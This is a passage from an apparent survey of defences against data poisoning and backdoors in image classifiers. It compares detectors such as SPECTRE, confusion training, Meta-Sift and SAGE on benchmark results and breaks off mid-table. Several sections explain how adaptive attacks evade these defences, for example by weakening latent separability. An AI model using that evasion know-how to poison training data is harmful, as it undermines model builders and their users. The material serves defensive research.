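- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If more of them come back as some other class than as their given label, the defender treats them as poisons. Chen and colleagues found this test the most reliable.

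With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, activation clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering on raw pixels. It made no errors on a traffic-sign dataset or a movie-review dataset. All of these poisons had wrong labels and made up between 10% and 33% of the attacked class, so they formed large clusters.

Natural variety can cause activation clustering to fail in the same way as spectral signatures. If k-means divided the 40 birds in the example using the two features unchanged, it would separate the poisons at a shift of 12. At a shift of 8, it would instead separate perched birds from flying ones, and the class would look clean because the split is even.

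### Whitening the features first

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, tries to remove natural variation before looking for poisons. As Han and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the average and spread of each class with robust statistics, which a few unusual points can't shift much. It then rescales the features so that ordinary images vary about equally in every direction, a step called whitening. If the images still vary widely in some directions, poisons are more likely to be the cause. SPECTRE ranks images along those directions by a measure called the QUE score and deletes those with the highest scores.

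Suppose the robust estimates recover the spread of the clean birds exactly. Whitening then divides the "perched or flying" feature by 3, which lowers its variance from 9 to 1, and leaves the trigger feature unchanged. The trigger direction now has the largest variance in both cases where spectral signatures failed, 6.76 in one and 2.43 in the other. If the defender scores the images by squared projection, the poisons get at least 38 in the class of 40 and at least 118 in the class of 400, while no clean bird gets more than 3.3.

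A ranking doesn't show where the poisons end, so the defender still has to decide how many images to delete. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons. It deleted 0.2% of the clean images when it found every poison and 0.5% when it found none. Those figures are consistent with a fixed quota of 225 images from one class, 1.5 times the true number of poisons. An auditor of scraped data wouldn't know that number, and could set the quota too low and leave poisons behind, or too high and delete more clean images.

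SPECTRE's results also vary by dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on backdoors in distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poisons on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

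### What changes when the labels are right

The usual explanation of why these methods work depends on the poisons being mislabeled. A truck labeled "bird" still has truck features, so the network can fit the label only if it responds more strongly to the trigger than to those features. Chen and colleagues add that a mislabeled poison still resembles its original class, and the network has to learn to distinguish that class from the one on the label. A correctly labeled bird with a trigger already has bird features, so the network has less need to separate it from the other birds.

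Correct labels also undermine the test that Chen and colleagues recommend. Suppose the clustering isolates every bird image with a trigger. A new network trained without these images would probably classify most of them as birds, which matches their labels, so the whole cluster would pass the test. The test might still work for the label-consistent attack, because that attack makes the birds hard to recognize. Judging by cluster size or silhouette avoids this problem, because neither depends on what the images show.

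Chen and colleagues also suggest having a person look at the average image of each cluster. In one poisoned traffic-sign cluster labeled as speed limits, the average plainly showed a stop sign. With a clean-label backdoor, the average would look like a blurred bird, but a trigger in the same corner of every image might show up more clearly than in any single image. Averaging wouldn't help with a hidden trigger, since the training images don't contain it.

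Targeted poisons are even harder to detect because there may be too few of them to form a distinct direction or cluster. The 50 poisoned frogs in the CIFAR-10 attack by Shafahi and colleagues would make up about 1% of their class, and a transfer-learning attack can use a single poison. The poisons also have no common trigger, although those aimed at the same target may share some of its features. Retraining can remove even these shared features, as happened when it moved the altered frog back among the other frogs in feature space.

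Neither Tran and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested targeted poisons, and Han and colleagues left activation clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE out of their targeted experiments. The nearest evidence comes from *Meta-Sift*, in which a spectral score did slightly worse than random choice on *Poison Frogs* images. The poisons apparently didn't vary along the direction that the score measured. They made up 10% of the class, so scarcity can't explain the result.

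### Label-consistent and hidden-trigger backdoors

Qi and colleagues included the label-consistent attack in their tests, with 150 poisons in CIFAR-10. The results are averages over three runs.

| Defense | Poisons found | Clean images deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 94.4% | 4.2% | 40.8% |
| Activation clustering | 33.3% | 1.0% | 62.2% |
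| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

SPECTRE detected these poisons despite their correct labels, probably because this attack makes the network rely on the trigger, much as mislabeled images do in a dirty-label attack. The poisoned class had a silhouette score of 0.40, between those for a dirty-label patch (0.47) and a dirty-label trigger blended faintly over the whole image (0.26).

Activation clustering probably scored 33.3% because it found all the poisons in one run and none in the other two. The 150 poisons were only 3% of their class, far below the 10% to 33% in the original tests, and in the other two runs k-means may have split the images by some natural difference between them. Spectral signatures missed about eight poisons on average, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. Eight poisons would be very few for this attack, so many more may have survived in one of the runs.

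Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures against their hidden-trigger backdoor on pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target class, so 11% of the class was poisoned. The filter found none of the poisons for most pairs and almost half of them for one. If it deleted 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons, as Tran and colleagues recommend, it removed 150 of the 900 images. Deleting 150 images at random would have caught about 17 poisons. Where the filter found none, the poisons must have scored lower than many clean images, which puts them near the middle of their class along the direction of greatest variation.

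That is surprising, because these poisons have features similar to those of another class and should be unusual for their own. The reason may be that the network was pretrained and then only fine-tuned. Its features had developed to describe ordinary photographs, so natural differences within the class could easily outweigh the poisons, as flying did in the bird example. A network trained from scratch would have more opportunity to learn features specific to an attack. The features also were not whitened, so SPECTRE might do better on the same images.

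### The 2026 backdoor comparison

Han and colleagues tested activation clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE on four clean-label backdoors. One was *Narcissus*, and the other three were versions of *Wicked Oddities* with different triggers: a patch (BadNets), an image mixed faintly into the picture (Blended) and a regular pattern of stripes (SIG). Each attack poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class, and each result averages ten runs.

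| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | | |
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| **Accuracy on clean images** | | | | |
| *Narcissus* | 95.2% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 53.6% |
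| Wicked-BadNets | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94.5% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 49.4% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated the *Narcissus* backdoor but had no real effect on the other three. The *Narcissus* trigger pushes images toward the target class, so poisons that already belong to that class may end up well beyond its ordinary members and form a compact group of their own. In the *Meta-Sift* tests, the spectral score was the best of the five on *Narcissus*, which fits this explanation. Someone checking labels would have no reason to reject such images, because they look like extreme examples of the correct class.

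The three *Wicked Oddities* results are harder to explain, because this attack also makes the network rely on the trigger, so its poisons should form a group as the label-consistent ones do. But the atypical images that the attacker selects may be unusual in many different ways, leaving their features too scattered for k-means to group. SPECTRE did somewhat better on the Blended and SIG triggers, which suggests that whitening revealed part of the signal. Confusion training, a detector based on training behavior, left almost the same success rates on those two.

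Han and colleagues do not report how many poisons and clean images these three defenses removed in the backdoor tests. Activation clustering and SPECTRE each lowered accuracy by about five points against *Narcissus*, so they may have deleted a large part of some classes along with the poisons. SPECTRE lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points on label-consistent and dirty-label backdoors in tests by Qi and colleagues, who apparently set roughly how many images it would delete.

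FLARE combines abnormal activations from all the hidden layers, on the theory that the layer where poisons stand out most varies from attack to attack. It uses a subset of these measurements to split the whole dataset into two clusters. It then flags the more stable cluster as poisoned, since poisons with the same trigger should stay closer together than ordinary images do.

FLARE gave the lowest attack success rate on all three *Wicked Oddities* attacks, but the retrained models classified only about half of the clean test images correctly. Han and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the amount of data FLARE discarded. If FLARE flagged a large group of clean images, the backdoor could have weakened simply because most of the dataset, including the poisons, was gone. The low success rates are therefore poor evidence that FLARE can tell these poisons from clean images, and a model with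 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be useless. Comparing FLARE with randomly deleting the same number of images would show how much of the effect came from detection.

### Breaking latent separability

These defenses all assume that a model trained on poisoned data separates poisoned and clean images of the same class in its feature space, also called latent space. Qi and colleagues call this latent separability. In 2018, Chen and colleagues thought that an attacker who controlled only the data had no obvious way to avoid this separation, though they called for further work.

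Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, broke the assumption that poisoned and clean images have different representations. Their attacker also controls the training, and trains the model to give the two kinds of images representations that a second network can't tell apart. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary dirty-label backdoor to 1.5%, but the adaptive version still succeeded 97.3% of the time. For activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. This is a serious problem for someone who downloads a finished model, but it doesn't directly affect an auditor who trains a network on scraped data, because the attacker doesn't control that training.

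Qi and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for that auditor's situation, in which the attacker can change only a small part of the dataset. In ordinary backdoor data, the trigger always appears with one label, so the network can learn it as a strong signal unrelated to the rest of the image. The adaptive attacks weaken that association, so the network has to use the trigger and the image content together. The poisons then spread out among the clean images instead of forming their own group.

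| Defense | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patch | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 97.5% | 89.0% | 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% | 93.1% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 1.1% | 97.5% | 87.8% | 76.0% |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% | 94.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% |

The table shows attack success after applying each defense and retraining the model, with 150 poisons that carry the target label. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisons in all six ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, but only 7% in the adaptive blended attack and none in the adaptive patch attack. Spectral signatures found 10% to 13% of the adaptive poisons. Deleting 225 images at random from a class of about 5,000 would remove 4% to 5% of the poisons.

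Activation clustering also found no poisons in the ordinary blended attack. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade the defense without knowing about it, as the *Wicked Oddities* results also show.

The adaptive attacks have limits. The blended version succeeded less often than the ordinary one even without a defense. Both adaptive attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisons approached 1,000, because a network can't easily learn a frequent trigger as a minor feature. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best flat boundary between the poisoned and clean groups, and some difference remained. A better detector might use that difference, but a defender would have to find the boundary without knowing which images were poisoned.

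The adaptive poisons that plant the backdoor also have wrong labels, so a label check with independent features might catch them. Qi and colleagues' attacks show that separation isn't inevitable when the attacker controls only the data. But they did not build a version in which every label is right, so they did not measure how well a clean-label attacker could suppress the separation.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) responds to these results by arguing that every defense needs some assumption about the data or the attack, because without one, finding a backdoor isn't a well-defined problem. It discusses an alternative to latent separability called incompatibility, which concerns how poisons affect the model instead of where they lie in feature space. Roughly, the assumption is that training on poisons doesn't help a model classify clean images, and training on clean images doesn't help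 it classify poisons. Suitably designed clean-label attacks can violate this assumption. The paper's example is the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, whose poisons are images of real birds labeled "bird", so training on them can still help a model recognize clean birds. SPECTRE found all of these poisons in the tests by Qi and colleagues, so an attack that violates one assumption may be easy to detect under the other.

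## Detectors that use training behavior or verified examples

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that every defense needs some assumption, and the face-recognition backdoor activated by sunglasses shows why. An attacker could plant it by adding correctly labeled photographs of one administrator in sunglasses, but an honest dataset could contain the same photographs because that administrator often wears sunglasses. Since the two datasets are identical, a method that sees only the dataset must give the same verdict on both.

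The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Other detectors assume that poisons behave differently from clean images during training, or that they resemble a few poisons the defender has already found.

### Isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observe in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that many poisons contribute nothing to an attack. A targeted attack needs the gradients of its poisons to resemble the gradient of the mislabeled target, as in gradient matching. An attacker who can change each image only slightly can achieve this resemblance for only some images.

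Yang and colleagues tested combinations drawn from 500 poisons to find the smallest group that could make the attack succeed by itself. That group contained 8% of the poisons for gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, and about 90% for bullseye polytope in transfer learning. They attribute the gap to the number of dimensions, because matching a gradient over a whole network is much harder than matching one over the last layer.

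During training, the effective poisons move away from their own class and toward the target. Each starts from a different image and follows a different path, so they don't end up close to their class or to one another. They don't necessarily have a high loss. A filter that deleted the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean images and fewer effective poisons.

EPIC first trains the network normally for a while. It then picks medoids from each class, which are images whose gradients best represent the rest of the class, and assigns every other image to the medoid with the closest gradient. If 1,000 of 5,000 frog images are medoids, EPIC assigns the other 4,000 to them, and some medoids may receive none. EPIC deletes those medoids, continues training on the remaining images, and repeats the check every few passes through the data. To save time, it compares gradients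 only at the input to the last layer. It needs no clean images or pretrained network.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Training | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| *Sleeper Agent* (backdoor) | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
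| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

EPIC did not lower accuracy when the network was already pretrained, but lowered it by five or six percentage points when it wasn't. The defender can reduce this loss by choosing fewer medoids. Cutting the medoids from 30% to 10% of the data raised accuracy from 87.1% to 92.5%, but also raised the success rate of gradient matching from 0.7% to 2.3%.

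Yang and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on the gradient-matching poisons, one of the few tests of these methods on a targeted attack. The attack's success rate fell from 45% to 10% with spectral signatures and 11% with activation clustering. These drops are larger than the theory behind the methods would suggest, but success rates alone don't show whether either method found the poisons.

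To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients cluster together. Yang and colleagues expect such poisons to require a great deal of computation and perhaps to be weaker, but they didn't try to make any.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

EPIC looks for signs of an attack as training proceeds. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that this does not use the defender's main advantage, which is that only the defender controls training once the attacker has supplied the data. The defender can therefore train a model solely to expose poisons.

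Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of clean images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. It starts from a model trained normally on the suspect dataset. At each further step, the model trains on two batches at once. One comes from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the clean set, and every image in it gets a random wrong label. The loss is

[loss on the suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on the mislabeled batch] / λ

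where λ is large enough for the mislabeled batch to dominate. The wrong labels change at every step, so the model can't memorize them.

A model trained this way is shown clean birds with every label except "bird", so it stops associating ordinary bird features with that label. None of the mislabeled images contains the trigger, so the model still associates the trigger with "bird". It therefore misclassifies most clean images but still gives the poisons their assigned label. The defender deletes the images whose assigned labels the model predicts, which is the opposite of what a loss filter does. The method runs for several rounds, each time discarding the images with the highest loss so that poisons make up more of what remains. It also limits deletions to classes that appear to have been attacked.

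On CIFAR-10, confusion training found every poison in both the label-consistent attack and a clean-label attack with the SIG stripes, while flagging 0.7% and 0.3% of the clean images, respectively. Against the adaptive patch and blended attacks, which were designed to defeat latent separation, it found 96% of the poisons. On a dataset with no poisons, it flagged 2.2% of the images.

Confusion training relies on scrambled labels to break the model's association between a class and its normal features, such as a bird's appearance, while leaving the association between the class and the trigger intact. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *ASSET* that this fails when the trigger is itself made of features typical of the class, as in *Narcissus*, because scrambling the labels then damages both associations. They also found that the results depended heavily on tuning and on the poisoning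 rate. This may be why Han and colleagues saw confusion training cut the success of *Narcissus* from 91% to 10% in a test where poisons made up 10% of the class.

Targeted poisons should also be hard for the method to detect, because they have no common trigger for the model to retain. In tests by Han and colleagues, bullseye polytope with a budget of 16 still succeeded in 70% of attempts after confusion training, down from 100%.

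### Opposite training goals for clean and suspect images

ASSET also uses a clean base set to force a difference between clean and poisoned images, but it doesn't scramble any labels. It alternates between training the model to lower its loss on the base set and training it to raise its loss on the suspect dataset. Most of the suspect dataset is clean and resembles the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel for clean images. Nothing in the base set resembles the poisons, so their loss stays high.

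In the first step, the loss is the variance of the model's raw scores for the different classes. With three classes, scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0 because they are all equal, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8. The second step uses the ordinary prediction loss for labeled data. For unlabeled data it can use the variance again, so ASSET can also check images used in self-supervised training.

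This simple version fails when poisons are rare, because a few poisons barely affect the average loss of a batch. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner step, in which a small network compares each suspect batch with clean images and selects the most likely poisons. Only those images go into the loss-raising step, so it raises the loss on clean images much less.

ASSET also avoids the fixed quota that makes spectral signatures and SPECTRE hard to use on scraped data. It sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags every image whose loss is extremely unlikely under that curve. This works as long as poisons make up less than half of the data.

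Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 attack settings. They report that only ASSET detected *Narcissus* when the model was trained from scratch, and that the existing methods all averaged below 26% detection on self-supervised data. ASSET predates *Wicked Oddities*, but Han and colleagues didn't include ASSET in their comparison, so its performance on those backdoors is unknown.

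Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. The smallest average error any detector can reach is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* measures how far apart the distributions of clean and poisoned images are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If poisons never occur naturally, *d* is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

This is consistent with *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, because "poisons never occur naturally" is an assumption about the attack. The assumption is reasonable for a computed noise pattern but false for sunglasses. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that a perfect detector exists, and the defender still has to find it using 1,000 clean images. In the tests, those images came from the benchmark's own test set, so they matched the training data about as closely as possible. If an auditor photographed a base set with their own camera, as Qi and colleagues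 suggest, the match would be looser, and ASSET might flag clean images that look unlike anything in the base set.

### One poison in the base set

A base set also has to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five defenses that rely on a base set, first with a clean one and then with one that contained a few bad examples.

| Defense | What it does | Measure | Clean base set | Bad examples added | Result |
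|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisons by their frequency patterns | Poisons found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Finds backdoored models | AUROC | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor from a model | Attack success | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor from a model | Attack success | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
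| MW-Net | Trains on data with wrong labels | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% |

With one poison in its base set, the frequency detector did far worse than random flagging, which would find half of the poisons. All the poisons in that test had the same patch, so a detector that learned to treat one as clean would probably miss the rest. I-BAU adds triggers to some of the base images and retrains the model to ignore the triggers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it uses too few of these images to outweigh the poisons in the base set.

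These tests used wrong labels or dirty-label backdoors, so the figures don't apply directly to clean-label poisons. But clean-label poisons are much more likely to get through human screening into a base set. Suppose 1% of a dataset consists of image-only poisons and reviewers perform as they did in the Meta-Sift study. Of every 1,000 images they approve, about nine would be poisons, and eight were enough to defeat I-BAU.

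### Choosing a base set from the poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for defenders who have no trusted source. It assumes that a model trained only on the clean part of a dataset will do badly on the poisoned part, and searches for the split that shows this most clearly. If *B* is the part used for training and θ(*B*) is the resulting model, Meta-Sift tries to choose *B* to maximize

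Σ *L*(θ(*B*), *x*), summed over all images *x* outside *B*

where *L* is the loss. *B* has to include equal numbers from each class and most of the dataset. Otherwise, the search could simply put the clean images on the wrong side.

Training a model for every possible split is infeasible, so Meta-Sift uses a second, very small network to give each image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. The main model takes a trial step with the images weighted this way. The small network then adjusts to put high-loss images outside *B*, and the main model repeats the step with the new weights. This takes only two passes through the data. Meta-Sift trains five such pairs of networks, runs them on randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and blurred copies of every image, and keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class.

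On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images under 12 attacks, including *Narcissus*, *Poison Frogs* and the label-consistent attack. None of the selected images was a poison in any run. The selection also stayed clean when they changed the share of clean-label poisons in the attacked class to 1% or 40%. At 50%, about 29% of the images selected from the class were *Narcissus* poisons. In a test on traffic signs, I-BAU cut a backdoor's success rate to 10.65% with images from Meta-Sift, but left it at 96.55% with images picked at random from the poisoned dataset.

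Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. This makes sense for a truck labeled "bird", but less so for a *Narcissus* poison, which is a bird whose trigger makes a network more likely to classify it as a bird. Meta-Sift excluded those poisons anyway, so its stated assumption may not fully explain why it works.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the method and had the whole dataset. The first altered the poisons until a model trained on clean data had almost no loss on them, which directly violates the assumption. The second altered them until already-trained copies of Meta-Sift gave them high weights. Meta-Sift still selected no poisons when rerun on the altered data. However, the alterations also ruined the *Narcissus* backdoor, whose success rate fell from 100% to 6% in the first test and 10% in the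 second. A dirty-label backdoor still worked about 90% of the time, but Meta-Sift kept its poisons out of the base set too. The tests therefore leave open whether a clean-label attack could evade Meta-Sift and still work.

Meta-Sift is good at finding 1,000 images that are almost certainly clean, but not at finding poisons. Han and colleagues turned it into a filter that deletes the 1,000 images with the lowest weights. The filter removed between 24 and 105 of 500 targeted poisons, while deleting 1,000 images at random would have removed 10.

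### Scoring images by similarity

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, needs far fewer verified images, but two of them must be poisons. For CIFAR-10, the verified set has 22 images, all from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons from the class the attacker altered. An image's score is

score(*x*) = Σ *g*ⱼ exp(τ *s*(*x*, *j*)) / Σ exp(τ *s*(*x*, *j*)), with both sums over the verified images *j*

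Here *g*ⱼ is 1 if verified image *j* is a poison and 0 if it is clean, *s*(*x*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of the feature vectors of *x* and *j*, and τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the verified images that *x* resembles. SAGE deletes *x* if the score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose τ is 13 and a suspect frog has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.8 to the two clean frogs, and 0.3 to the 18 clean images from other classes. Its score is 0.78, so SAGE deletes it. If the similarities to the poisons and the clean frogs were swapped, the score would be 0.21 and SAGE would keep the frog. The images from other classes barely affect these scores, but they keep SAGE from deleting ordinary trucks and airplanes that resemble neither kind of frog.

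A classifier trained on so few examples would overfit, so SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to them. Its features come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. The network learned to predict an image's class by the same similarity rule, with class labels in place of *g*. Because the network never trains on the suspect data, poisons can't change the features SAGE uses to detect them.

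The paper gives two values of τ, 13.0 and 3.5, for what appears to be the same network. At 3.5, the suspect frog would score only 0.36 and stay in the dataset, so anyone reproducing the method with its fixed cutoff needs to know which value is right.

### Results for SAGE and EPIC

The table shows the results for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a perturbation budget of 16. Each row averages 20 attacks.

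| Attack | Success without defense | Poisons found by SAGE | Clean images deleted | Success after SAGE | Poisons found by EPIC | Clean images deleted | Success after EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 496.9 | 272 | 0% | 454.0 | 8,736 | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 495.5 | 336 | 0% | 480.7 | 8,756 | 15% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 480.4 | 417 | 5% | 59.5 | 20,115 | 5% |

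SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average at every budget tested, and never deleted more than 2% of the training set. Its recall was much higher than Deep k-NN's on the same attacks. If the features grouped images only by subject, clean frogs would resemble the verified poisons about as often as they resembled the verified clean frogs, and SAGE would delete roughly half of the 4,500 clean frogs. It deleted at most 506 clean images, so the poisons must share something else that the network can detect. This may be the texture of the added noise, though Han and colleagues don't identify it.

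In transfer learning, EPIC found most of the poisons but deleted almost a fifth of the dataset. In training from scratch, it deleted about 40% of the data but only 12% of the gradient-matching poisons. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 200 poisons instead of 60. The poisons' share of the dataset therefore rose from 1% to about 1.5%, but the attack still almost always failed.

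Yang and colleagues' account can explain this. If only 8% of gradient-matching poisons matter, or 40 out of 500, the 60 that EPIC deleted could include nearly all 40. But the gradient-matching results are hard to trust for any of the defenses. At a budget of 8, Deep k-NN deleted only about 205 images, 19 of them poisons, and the attack's success still fell from 75% to 10%. Test accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 89.7%, so the training runs with and without a defense probably differed, as on Tiny ImageNet, which may have weakened the attack. SAGE's recall doesn't depend on how the final model trains, so it is the more reliable result.

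Both methods did worse on Tiny ImageNet. SAGE found 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and reduced the attack's successes from six in 20 attempts to two. EPIC deleted 40,036 of the 100,000 images but didn't change the attack's success rate. The deleted images included 87 poisons, while deleting the same number at random would have removed about 100. In Yang and colleagues' own test of the same attack and dataset, EPIC reduced the attack's successes from four in ten attempts to none.

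SAGE was also less effective against clean-label backdoors:

| Attack | Success without defense | After confusion training | After SAGE | Accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 9.9% | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 80.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 56.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% | 94.0% |

On the three *Wicked Oddities* attacks, only FLARE left a lower success rate than SAGE, and it ruined the model's accuracy. After SAGE, the backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images. Han and colleagues don't report how many backdoor poisons SAGE found. It may have missed some because *Wicked Oddities* picks atypical images, and two of them may not represent the others well.

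### Where the two verified poisons come from

Han and colleagues suggest that verified poisons could come from expert inspection, data forensics or the investigation of an earlier incident. In their experiments, they already knew which images were poisons and gave two of them to SAGE.

To use SAGE, an auditor would first have to find some poisoned images. At the 1% poisoning rate in these tests, an expert who recognized every poison would need to inspect about 200 random images to find two. Reviewers who catch 14% of poisons, the upper limit for image-only attacks in the Meta-Sift study, would need to inspect about 1,400 images and would wrongly flag almost 130 clean ones. They could not tell which two of their roughly 130 suspects were real poisons. At the 0.05% rate reported for *Narcissus*, even the expert would need to inspect about 4,000 images. SAGE is therefore most useful after someone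 has detected an attack, for instance by tracing a misclassified input back to a few training images. It could then help find the rest.

Another problem is that the verified clean images could themselves be poisoned. In these tests, 10% of the altered class was poisoned. If ordinary reviewers approved the two "clean" frogs, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one was a poison. Han and colleagues assume that the verified images are never poisoned and didn't test SAGE with any that were.

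The verified images also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. Covering all 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet with two images each would take 2,000 verified images, which is the size of the base sets that SAGE is supposed to replace.

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but don't test any. An attacker could try to make the poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images. Both are difficult for someone who knows neither the feature network nor which images the defender will verify. The attacker could also make the poisons less similar to one another, which breaks the assumption that two of them can represent the rest. This requires no knowledge of the defender's choices, but Han and colleagues expect it to make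 each poison less effective.

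## Training methods that weaken poisons without finding them

A defender can keep every image and change how the model trains so that poisons do less harm. Unlike detecting and deleting poisons, this does not require knowing which images are poisoned.

### Why a small change can spoil a poison

An attacker who uses gradient matching has little room to work with. Each pixel may change by only 8 or 16 levels, but the image's gradient has to end up pointing in a very different direction. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, measured the mismatch as

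1 − cos(gradient of the mislabeled target, gradient of the altered training image)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way. As they varied the alteration to one training image, the mismatch was low only in narrow valleys. Many images have no such valley within the budget, which fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that few gradient-matching poisons are effective.

A small further change to a poison's pixels can move it out of the low-loss region where its gradient matches the target's. A clean photograph of a frog doesn't depend on such exact pixel values, so adding the same kind of change to every training image can ruin the poisons while doing little harm to the clean images. This works only against attacks that depend on exact pixel values, so a bold patch in the corner needs a different remedy.

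### Mixup and CutMix

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Mixup, a common form, blends two images and their labels:

*x̃* = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ

*ỹ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ

λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, a poisoned frog image blended with a clean truck image gets a label that is 70% frog and 30% truck. A pixel change of 16 levels shrinks to about 11, and a faint truck covers the picture.

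CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If λ is the share of the original image that remains, the rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times the image's, so at λ = 0.75 a 16-by-16 square covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. Cutout blacks out a rectangle and doesn't change the label. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

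Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested all four in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). They compare a targeted attack to gerrymandering because the attack puts the target in a small pocket of the wrong class among correctly classified images. Mixup makes the model's output change gradually from one training image to another, which should remove such pockets.

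The first test used a backdoor attack that added a visible 4-by-4 patch to images from one CIFAR-10 class without changing their labels. Each result is an average of four runs.

| Training | Attack success, whole class stamped | Accuracy | Attack success, 10% of class stamped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

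Mixup makes the patch fainter but leaves it whole, so the model can still learn it. CutMix sometimes cuts through the patch or covers it, so the model has to learn more from the rest of the image. Borgnia and colleagues report that CutMix raised accuracy by nine points, but only when the attacker had stamped the patch on every image in the class. The undefended model had probably learned the patch instead of the class, and so failed on most clean test images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set. When the attacker stamped only some of the images, which is more realistic, accuracy rose by one point.

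### Attacks that anticipate the augmentation

The second test used gradient matching with a budget of 16 and a poisoning rate of 1%. In the adaptive version, the attacker computed the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. This breaks the assumption that the attacker won't anticipate the augmentation.

Borgnia and colleagues included differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) for comparison. It shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise, so that no single image can move the model far.

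| Training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy |
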